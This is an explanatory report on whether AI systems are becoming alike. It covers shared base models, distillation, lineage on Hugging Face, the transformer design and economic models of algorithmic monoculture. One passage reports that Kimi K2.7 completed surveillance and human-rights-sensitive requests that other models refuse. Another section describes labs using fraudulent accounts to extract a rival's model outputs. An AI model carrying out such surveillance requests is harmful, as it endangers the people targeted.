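# Are today's AI systems becoming alike, and does that predict convergence among future agents?

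## What it means for AI systems to be alike

Many makers of competing AI products start from the same few large models, train on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods. Researchers have also found that models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes, give similar answers to open questions and encode information in similar ways. These similarities may be early evidence that the AI agents of later decades, competing with one another and perhaps choosing their own successors, will be alike. They may also be a temporary result of how a young industry builds its products.

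Coding assistants from rival companies can be built on the same family of models. In March 2026 users of Composer 2, a new model from the code-editor company Cursor, spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi after weighing each candidate's results on tests of coding knowledge against its running cost and speed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the next version, Composer 2.5, began from the same base. In July the rival company Cognition launched SWE-1.7, which it had trained from Kimi K2.7-Code,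 according to LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* (2026).

Worry about this pattern usually starts from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report by more than a hundred people. The report introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It treated "homogenization", the reliance of many applications on the same methods, as a defining feature of the approach. In its account, machine learning first let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning then let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share a trained model. By 2021 developers were adapting almost all leading language-processing models from a handful, such as BERT and T5, so improvements and flaws in one of those models could spread to everything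 built on it.

In the ethics chapter of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, "homogenization" refers more narrowly to people facing the same judgement wherever they turn because the same model is behind every decision. Bommasani and colleagues credited that idea to earlier work by Creel and Hellman. They took the related term "algorithmic monoculture", which means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or closely related ones, from Kleinberg and Raghavan. The worry about decision software is therefore a little older than the report, which extended it to a whole way of building AI. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that homogenization "is not inevitable".

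### Five kinds of likeness

Two AI systems can be alike in their components, their decisions, their free-form output, their internal representations, or their values and goals. Components are the simplest to define. They include the trained model, the network design, the training data, and the suppliers of chips and computing services. They are a matter of record where companies disclose them.

AI systems can be alike in how they choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as accepting or rejecting a job application. Suppose three employers each use screening software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the three programs err independently, a qualified person who applies to all three has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same program, the chance is 20%. Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the same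 result from every system more often than they would if the systems were independent. A case that every available system gets wrong is a systemic failure, which an applicant cannot avoid by applying elsewhere.

How much agreement counts as excess depends on the null model, the assumption about how often independent systems would agree. Suppose half of the applicants have CVs in an unusual layout, and every screening program wrongly rejects 35% of those and 5% of the rest. Each program wrongly rejects 20% of applicants overall, so a null model that treats all applicants alike predicts that three unconnected programs would all wrongly reject the same person 0.8% of the time. The actual rate would be about 2%, because the programs find the same CVs hard. An auditor who used the 0.8% baseline would wrongly attribute the difference to shared software. Researchers face the same problem when they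 look for correlated errors, where different models get the same questions wrong, often with the same wrong answer. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of a connection than a shared right one, because unconnected models can each reach the right answer by solving the question.

Free-form output is text, code or images with no fixed list of options. To measure likeness in such output, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) sampled 50 answers from a model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, converted each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) representing its meaning, and calculated how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. For most prompts the average was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, and answers from one model often read as paraphrases of each other. Outputs can also become more alike in wording without becoming more alike in ideas. *The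 Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared code that people had submitted to the same contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Submissions had become more alike in their literal syntax, but the paper found no evidence that they had become more alike in approach. Because the submissions came from people using AI tools, the result bears on the tools' influence more than on the models themselves.

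A representation is the list of numbers by which a network encodes an input internally. Two networks number their parts differently, so researchers can't compare the lists directly and instead compare which inputs lie close together in each network. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes feeding the same animal names into two models and checking whether "cat" lies nearer to "dog" than to "jellyfish" in both. Representational convergence means that different networks come to place the same pairs of inputs near each other or far apart. The Platonic representation hypothesis, from 2024, is the claim that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

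Values and goals are what a system favours or pursues across many situations. They are the hardest of the five to observe because researchers must infer them from decisions and text, and two systems can refuse the same request for different reasons.

Two systems can be alike in one way and differ in another. Cognition's SWE-1.7 is a direct descendant of Kimi K2.7, yet the two can make opposite decisions. Cognition reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, and that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness. In one surveillance scenario, Cognition found that Kimi K2.7 carried out the request in all eight samples and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. The company was testing its own product, and eight samples of one scenario cannot show how often the two models differ. Systems built differently can also behave alike. A chess program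 with hand-written rules and a neural network that learned by playing itself share almost no components, yet both will find the one move that avoids checkmate.

### How developers make a language model, and what it can inherit

A language model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers begin by collecting and filtering text, and models can become alike at this stage because companies draw on the same sources. In its review of earlier work, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgement, lists collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the likely reasons why models answer alike. Models trained on the same data can also learn the same errors. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, from which models often learn to use green grass as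 a cue for recognising a cow. They add that proprietary data often outweighs public data in commercial models, which limits how much of the likeness shared sources can explain.

In the next stage, pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next word or piece of a word throughout this text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model. At this point, a company can adopt another's network design and still train its own weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis found such borrowing in Kimi K2.7-Code, whose configuration file lists the text design of DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different Chinese company.

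Post-training then shapes the model's manner, helpfulness and refusals. The developers show the model examples of instructions with good answers, train it on pairs or rankings of better and worse answers, and finally reward it for correct results. How much of a model's character comes from this stage matters for likeness, because companies that share a base model do their own post-training. Fortier and colleagues tested this by post-training Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model from Meta, on 950 general examples and 35 metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. Across 100 requests for a metaphor about time, the most common answer was still a river, at 48%. They concluded that post-training reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining and does not introduce new ones.

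The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, and the controlled tests covered only one small model and five topics. Still, a single example was enough to strengthen a metaphor that the model already favoured. If the pattern holds for larger models, two companies that start from the same base model will share many of its habits unless they train hard against them. The experiment also involved a second line of inheritance, because the model was trained on metaphors written by Claude, a model from another company, Anthropic.

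Adapting a model passes on its weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations can host and modify it. Cursor, for example, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot had made K2.5 by training an earlier base model on about 15 trillion further pieces of text and images. Cursor continued pretraining K2.5 on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training favours the more successful attempts. Any flaw in the earlier base model can reach Cursor's model unless someone finds it and trains it out.

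Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one, and it needs no access to the other model's weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that Anthropic and US government officials have accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 in this way to train Kimi K3. The accusation remains unproven, but distillation is widely used. So two systems share ancestry if they descend from the same model, or if their developers trained them on the same data or on each other's output.

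Systems can also become alike after training, while they work together. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of AI agents that write code, screen job applicants or review papers under a coordinating agent. In the hiring experiments, demographic disparities persisted even after the researchers removed the biased agent from the group, and mixing models from different sources did not remove the risks. The experiments covered only groups with a coordinator, so they don't show what happens among competing agents.

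### Likeness by descent and likeness by adaptation

Biologists distinguish two reasons why different animals resemble each other. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper have the same arrangement of limb bones because both animals inherited it from a common ancestor, although one flies and the other swims. An insect's wing does the same job as a bat's but has no bones. Flight evolved separately in the two lines, and both arrived at a broad, light surface that pushes against the air.

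AI systems can be alike for the same two reasons. The shared-cause explanation is that their developers made them from the same parts, data and methods, while the shared-solution explanation is that the task or the world allows few good solutions, so separate efforts arrive at the same one. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 plainly have a shared cause, like the bat and the whale. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a possible example of a shared solution, in seven independently developed models that predict how atoms interact. The models organised atomic environments in very similar ways despite differences in design and data, and preserved relationships such as the trends of the periodic table. One would expect chemistry to allow few good solutions, but a common cause may also have contributed, because developers commonly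 train such models on results from the same family of quantum-mechanical approximations.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to compare systems whose origins have as little in common as possible. Quanta Magazine notes that if two models trained on the same data grow alike as they improve, they may only be learning the quirks of that data. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of a shared solution, and similarity between a text model and an image model is better still.

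The explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI systems are alike because they have found the same solution, the likeness should survive a change of suppliers, data and methods, and it should increase as systems get better at their tasks. It should also be confined to tasks with few good solutions, such as predicting the forces between atoms, and not extend to tasks with many, such as writing a story. If systems are alike because of a shared cause, such as common suppliers or data, the likeness will last only as long as that cause does. New companies with their own data and designs could end it, so present-day evidence would be a weak guide to agents several decades away.

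But the effects of a shared cause can last a very long time. Bats and whales still have the limb plan of an ancestor that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, because each generation copies the one before. AI systems that train or select their successors could likewise pass down an early design long after there was any good reason to prefer it. Both explanations can also be true of a single case. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but their wings evolved separately.

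### What convergence among future agents would mean

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards an aim with little supervision. In a future economy, companies, governments and individuals might run many agents that compete for customers, money and computing power. Some agents might also choose or design the models that replace them. Owners would copy the agents that succeed, and unsuccessful designs would run out of funding. Future agents would converge if this competition left them with the same abilities, designs or goals, and little variety survived.

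Ecologists measure the diversity of a community by its entropy, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applies this measure to the outputs of language models. If each species has a share *p* of the community, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is high when many species are common and zero when there is only one. If each agent design counts as a species, ten designs with a tenth of the agents each have an entropy of about 3.3. If one design grows to 91% and the other nine keep 1% each, all ten still exist, but the entropy falls to about 0.7. The result also depends on what counts as a species. If a thousand agents run on one base model but pursue a thousand different goals, the entropy is zero when they are grouped by base model and high when they are grouped by goal.

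Some reasons to care about variety are practical. Attackers who find a flaw in one agent can use it against every copy, and someone misjudged by one system can get a real second opinion only from a system that works differently. Other people value variety for its own sake, and think a future with many ways of thinking and living is better than one good way repeated everywhere. Uniformity also has advantages. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that an improvement to a common base reaches everyone at once. Variety also doesn't help when a question has one right answer, as in arithmetic, so someone who values variety can accept agents that all have the same abilities but will mind much more if they all have the same goals.

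## Records of what current systems are built from

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The fullest record of which AI models descend from which is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. Many of these models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model further for a particular use, and a developer who uploads one can name the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these declarations across all 1.86 million models on the site and joined them into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own. In other trees, some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

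Developers also declare other ways of deriving a model. They can quantize it (store its weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run), attach a small trained add-on called an adapter, or merge the weights of several models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which uses the same July 2025 snapshot of the site, counts about 3.02 million links of all these kinds. Laufer and colleagues compared only models related by fine-tuning, because quantized models and adapters seldom have descendants and a merged model has more than one parent.

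To measure family resemblance, they used each model's metadata, a short structured entry that lists "traits" such as its licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each entry, gave more weight to terms that appear in few entries, and treated the weighted counts as a vector. Like Fortier and colleagues, they measured similarity by how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 0 meaning that two entries share no terms. The main patterns held under two other measures, and also when they applied all three to model cards, the free-text descriptions that about two thirds of the models have.

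On Hugging Face, models from the same family were considerably more alike than models picked at random. Siblings, two models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more like each other than either was like the parent. Siblings therefore seem to change in similar ways, because random changes would make them less like each other than like the parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten at random. Each child still shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they have mostly changed different ones. If every child instead changes the same ten traits in the same way, each still shares 90 with the parent, but the siblings share all 100.

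Laufer and colleagues then looked at how traits changed from parent models to their children. The licence changed in about 15% of some 320,000 links between parent and child models. They arranged the 20 most common licences in a single order, and 84% of the changes ran forwards along it, compared with about half if changes were random. The order begins with the restrictive licences of companies such as Google and Meta and ends mostly with looser ones, so licences tended to loosen, even though dropping a restriction can break the original terms. The listed languages drifted towards English, and base models that list many languages produced children that list one or a few. A parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation.

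This drift suggests that developers who have no contact with one another face the same pressures and respond in the same way. Laufer and colleagues infer that there is a large market for products in English, and that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of breaching a licence. Some of the likeness probably comes from fine-tuning software, which writes the same phrases into thousands of model cards. Siblings also name the same parent in their metadata, which would raise their similarity if the comparison included those entries. Still, if developers across the whole site face the same pressures, models from unrelated parents will drift the same way, and replacing one dominant parent with several would not bring back much variety. But these pressures come from a market and a website, so they can change quickly.

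A model's metadata doesn't show how it behaves. A model whose entry lists only English may still answer well in French, and its licence doesn't affect which questions it gets wrong. SWE-1.7 is derived from Kimi K2.7, yet the two made opposite decisions about surveillance in Cognition's tests. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. It tests descent by giving models from the Llama and Qwen families 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collecting five answers to each prompt.

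The trees also show only the parentage that developers choose to declare, and only one kind of parentage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, and explicitly excludes models that share only a design or code. Distillation passes on no weights, so it also falls outside that definition. The best-known commercial models are missing because their makers don't publish the weights.

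### The suppliers of closed models

Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights or dataset size for several of their largest systems. Outsiders therefore cannot trace which of these models were built from which, and have to look at who uses them instead.

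AI use in programming is highly concentrated. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) traced 136.1 million pieces of public work on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to particular AI coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 77% of them. Together with Cursor and Replit Agent, it accounted for 91%, while the 16 smallest agents shared 1%. The exact shares are unreliable because the count treats different kinds of work as equal units. For OpenAI's Codex, it counts pull requests, which are bundles of changes submitted for approval, but for Replit Agent, it counts the snapshots saved after every prompt. It also leaves out private code, where most companies work. Even after a large correction, a few products would still account for most of the public work.

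One product can run on many models, though. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced July 2026 figures from Ramp, a payment-card company that estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses. The list includes ten versions of Claude. Opus 4.8 came first with 28.0%, and Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, had 3.5%. The ten figures add up to only 63%, so the ranking is safer to use than the shares. Businesses evidently spend on several generations at once, which gives them more variety than a single model would. But all ten versions come from one company, so they are likely to share much of their data and methods.

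### Distillation between laboratories

Rival suppliers' models can also share ancestry through distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so a company's products often share a teacher. Distilling another company's models is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

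According to Anthropic, the prompts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives another model worked examples to imitate. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, training its own model to produce answers Claude would approve of. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is right, distillation is an ongoing process that keeps a follower close to whichever model is currently best.

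In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On September 30, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked a core group of the accounts involved to people connected with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers that statement and a later report, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their newest models heavily on output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The sources said the laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences.

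Nobody has independently published the server logs or training data that would settle these claims. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and China's government rejects the accusations. The accusers sell competing products, and Anthropic's February post also uses the episode to argue for chip export controls. However, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted that three American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) separately described extraction attempts that month. Large-scale extraction probably happened, but how much it shaped any particular model is much less certain.

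US labs also train on Chinese models' output. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines' model Inkling learned partly from early training data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models. As the previous section described, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5's weights. If any of Moonshot's alleged exchanges with Claude were used to train K2.5, Inkling and Composer 2 both descend indirectly from Claude, and no declaration on Hugging Face would reveal it.

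The amount of text involved looks small, but volume is a poor guide to influence. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot ran to 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), they would total about 7 billion tokens, or roughly one two-thousandth of the 15 trillion in Kimi K2.5's later pretraining. But developers would probably use such text in post-training, where the datasets are much smaller, and in the experiment by Fortier and colleagues a single example strengthened a metaphor that the model already favoured. A later section describes controlled experiments on what distillation passes on, which are better evidence of influence than the size of the campaigns.

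### One network design

Nearly all of these models also share a network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. To predict the next piece of text, its central operation, attention, scores every earlier piece for relevance and combines information from those pieces in proportion to their scores. A second operation processes each position separately, and the network repeats both operations over dozens of layers. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that all current frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, use this architecture.

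The variations are mostly shared as well. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which split the second operation into many sub-networks and activate only a few for each piece of text, so a model can hold far more weights than it uses at any moment. Published weights come with a configuration file that lets outsiders check such details. That is how SemiAnalysis found DeepSeek-V3's text design inside Kimi K2.7-Code. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what people in the industry say.

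Two kinds of alternative have attracted serious investment. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers with state-space layers. Attention compares every piece of text with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. A state-space layer instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The summary loses detail, so designers keep some attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in 2025, uses about nine state-space layers for each attention layer. The second kind is the diffusion language model. A conventional model writes from left to right, whereas a diffusion model starts from a blanked-out passage and fills it in over several steps. LLaDA, a diffusion model that researchers in China released in 2025, still uses a transformer to do the filling in. Neither alternative has yet removed attention from a leading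 model.

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* gives a reason to doubt that the transformer dominates because it is the best design. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled it badly. They later found that graphics chips, developed for video games, could do the necessary multiplications in parallel. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a 2013 paper that did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

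The transformer fits this account well. The recurrent networks that came before it read text one word after another, which left most of a graphics chip idle. A transformer processes all positions in a training passage at once. As transformers spread, chipmakers and software developers optimised for them, which made other designs harder to try. Mamba, the leading state-space design, also fits this account. Its inventors designed it to suit graphics chips from the start, and the second version reorganised the calculation to use more of the large matrix multiplications that those chips do fastest.

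Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how well a rejected design would have worked on chips made for it. Separate laboratories keep finding that the transformer works best, but they all compare designs on the same kind of hardware. If Hooker is right, that shared hardware explains why current designs are alike, and agents that ran on very different chips might settle on another design. Other industries have also had periods when one design dominated, and a later section looks at how long those lasted.

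A shared design affects what networks can learn easily, but two transformers trained on different text can still differ in what they know and how they behave.

### Turnover among the leading models

The design has stayed the same, but the leading models have changed quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much longer than three months. According to Epoch's count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

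The companies behind those models have changed much less. Of the first five record-setting models in Epoch AI's list since September 2024, four came from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o3-pro took the record from o3, a closely related OpenAI model. Epoch AI also found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

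In March 2026, the top four companies on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, were within 25 rating points of one another, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI, in fourth place, had 1,481, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. But two models can win equally often with quite different answers, so close ratings don't show that the models are alike.

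The shared parent models have changed too. The models that Bommasani and colleagues named in 2021, such as BERT and T5, no longer underlie the leading language products, and OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its paid service in January 2024. In 2026 Cursor and Cognition both built on Kimi. A flaw in one parent may therefore affect products for a shorter time than it would have in 2021, as long as developers start again from a new parent. Often, though, a model with a new name is built from earlier weights, as Kimi K2.5 is.

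### Models that help build their successors

Developers now also use existing models to build new ones, so each generation is linked to the last even when its weights are new. In the June essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. They also describe an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed code changes.

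In September Anthropic published a broader measure, based on internal records such as Slack messages. It rates each piece of research and development from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached this level for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved Claude at least as a collaborator, and none had reached AL5. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

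Distillation deepens shared ancestry most directly when a company uses a model's output to train its successor. If Claude writes example answers for the next Claude, or grades its attempts, the new model learns the old one's preferences along with its skills.

Code is a looser connection. A program that speeds up training should have little effect on what the finished model says, but one that decides which web pages to keep has a large effect. If Claude both writes and reviews that second program, a mistake that Claude tends to miss can get through both steps. The same could happen across companies if engineers at several laboratories relied on the same coding assistant, although nobody has published figures on how much of one laboratory's training code another's model wrote.

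Models may also influence which ideas researchers try. Anthropic took 129 moments in which one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A Claude judge might favour ideas like its own, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This makes a general bias towards Claude's suggestions unlikely, but the judge and the models could still favour the same kinds of experiment, which would matter more as researchers came to follow the suggestions.

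Automated research could either entrench the transformer or help to displace it. Favaro and Clark write that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude excels at this. Faster refinement of the existing design would make it harder for a new one to catch up. But Claude has also become very good at making code run faster. On a standard test that Anthropic gives each new model, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Such optimisation could let researchers try designs that current chips handle badly, and so weaken the hardware lottery. Anthropic says people still choose which problems to work on, so laboratories can direct Claude towards refining the transformer or developing alternatives.

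## Economic models of why organisations choose the same system

A company that buys a hiring tool or a coding assistant usually considers how well the product works for the company itself. Its choice also affects how much its decisions overlap with those of rivals that bought the same product, and some of the harm from that overlap falls on the rivals. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this choice to find out when organisations adopt the same system and whether doing so benefits them.

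### Two firms and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human judge or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a human judge. The human judges make their mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

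In this example, three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0. Under the Mallows model, the probability of each possible ranking is proportional to *q* raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. If *q* is 0.5, each additional wrong pair halves a ranking's probability. Human judges have a *q* of 0.5 and put the best candidate first 57% of the time, while the algorithm has a *q* of 0.45 and does so 61% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

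| | Rival uses a human judge | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human judge | 4.78 | 4.67 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.01 | 4.75 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 5.01 instead of 4.78 if the rival uses a human judge, and 4.75 instead of 4.67 if the rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 4.75 each, less than the 4.78 they would each get if both kept their human judges. A firm that went back to its human judge alone would drop to 4.67.

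The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 6.00 to 6.32 but lowers that of the second from 3.56 to 3.18. With human judges, the first firm misses the best candidate 43% of the time, and the second firm's independent judge then picks that candidate 73% of the time. With the algorithm, the first firm misses the best candidate only 39% of the time, but the second firm then uses the same faulty ranking and picks that candidate only 69% of the time.

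A second, independent ranking catches some of the first one's mistakes because it needs more errors to produce a bad hire. Suppose a firm uses an algorithm to rank three candidates and hires the second-best. If the next firm uses a new human judge, at least two of the three pairs must be in the wrong order for the worst candidate to rank above the best, which happens 24% of the time. If it reuses the algorithm's ranking, one pair is already wrong and one more error puts the worst above the best, which happens 31% of the time.

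Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under the Mallows model, this trap exists for any set of candidate values and any level of human accuracy. Their proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with a human judge. If both firms adopt this algorithm, each does worse than if both had kept their human judges, because a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly better, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, yet both still do worse than they would have with human judges. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

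Both firms adopt the algorithm and both lose by it only if it is better than the human judges, but not by too much. In the example, this happens when the algorithm's *q* is between about 0.44 and 0.47. If *q* is 0.48, one firm adopts the algorithm and the other does better by keeping its human judge. If *q* is 0.40, both adopt the algorithm and both gain, with 4.86 each. If a shared tool keeps improving while the private alternatives do not, firms will therefore pass through a period in which adopting it leaves them both worse off, and then both gain from it.

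### How large the loss can be

In the example above, the firms lose about 0.6% of the value of their hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case where the loss is about 4%, and another, with three firms and four candidates, where each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also show that the total value of the hires can fall from positive to negative if some candidates would cost a firm more than they produce. The loss disappears under other assumptions about how judges make mistakes. In the Plackett-Luce model, where a judge fills the ranking one place at a time and better candidates are more likely to get each place, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In one simulation with 15 candidates, a firm did better by sharing its rival's algorithm than by using an equally accurate independent judge.

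In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found that the best possible total value of firms' hires is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses its own source of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources. It follows from comparing the firms' actual hires with those in the best arrangement. Some of the people a firm would have hired in the best arrangement have already gone to a rival, so their value isn't lost. The others are still available, and the firm could have expected to do at least as well as hiring them by switching its source of advice. Since it chose not to switch, it must already be doing at least that well. The firms' total is therefore at least as large as the value of either group, and one of the groups accounts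 for at least half of the best possible total.

The ceiling of two requires that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the sources are systematically biased, the ceiling rises with the bias, and if the bias can be arbitrarily strong, there is no ceiling. The paper describes the result as reassuring, but a ceiling of two still allows firms to lose half the value they could have had.

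Firms may also avoid some of the loss by acting strategically on the shared ranking instead of simply following it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that this can greatly increase total value.

These models show how sensible choices can leave everyone worse off, but they don't show how much real firms lose. That depends on how accurate the real alternatives are and how often they make the same mistakes, and the frequency of shared mistakes is hard to measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement between language models shrank, and sometimes reversed, once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. A later section covers such measurements, including a hiring simulation that uses real language models.

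### Markets with many employers

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the model to many firms and a large pool of applicants who outnumber the jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture all firms see the same error, and under "polyculture" each firm's error is independent. A firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above its cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

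Employers do better under polyculture, where each firm judges applicants independently, and the advantage over monoculture grows with the number of firms. An applicant gets a job if their best score clears the cutoff. With enough firms, every applicant's best score includes about the same amount of luck, so their true values decide who is hired, as long as very large errors are rare enough. Together the firms hire almost only the strongest applicants, even if each one judges badly and knows nothing of the others' opinions. Under monoculture an applicant has one score however many firms there are, so errors still affect who is hired.

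Applicants do better on average under monoculture. In a simple example, two firms together have jobs for half of a pool of equally good applicants, and half of the applicants prefer each firm. If the firms use the same score, both make offers to the same top half, and everyone who gets a job gets it at the firm they prefer. If the firms score independently, each has to make offers to its own top 29% to fill its places. Most successful applicants then have only one offer, and about 41% end up at the firm they like less.

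The same number of people get jobs whether employers share a screening program or screen independently. This qualifies the first section's arithmetic about three employers who share a program, which kept each program's pass mark fixed. If the number of jobs is fixed instead, employers who screen independently raise their pass marks, because more people would otherwise pass at least one screen. The original arithmetic still applies where there is no limit on acceptances, as when a bank lends to every applicant it considers safe.

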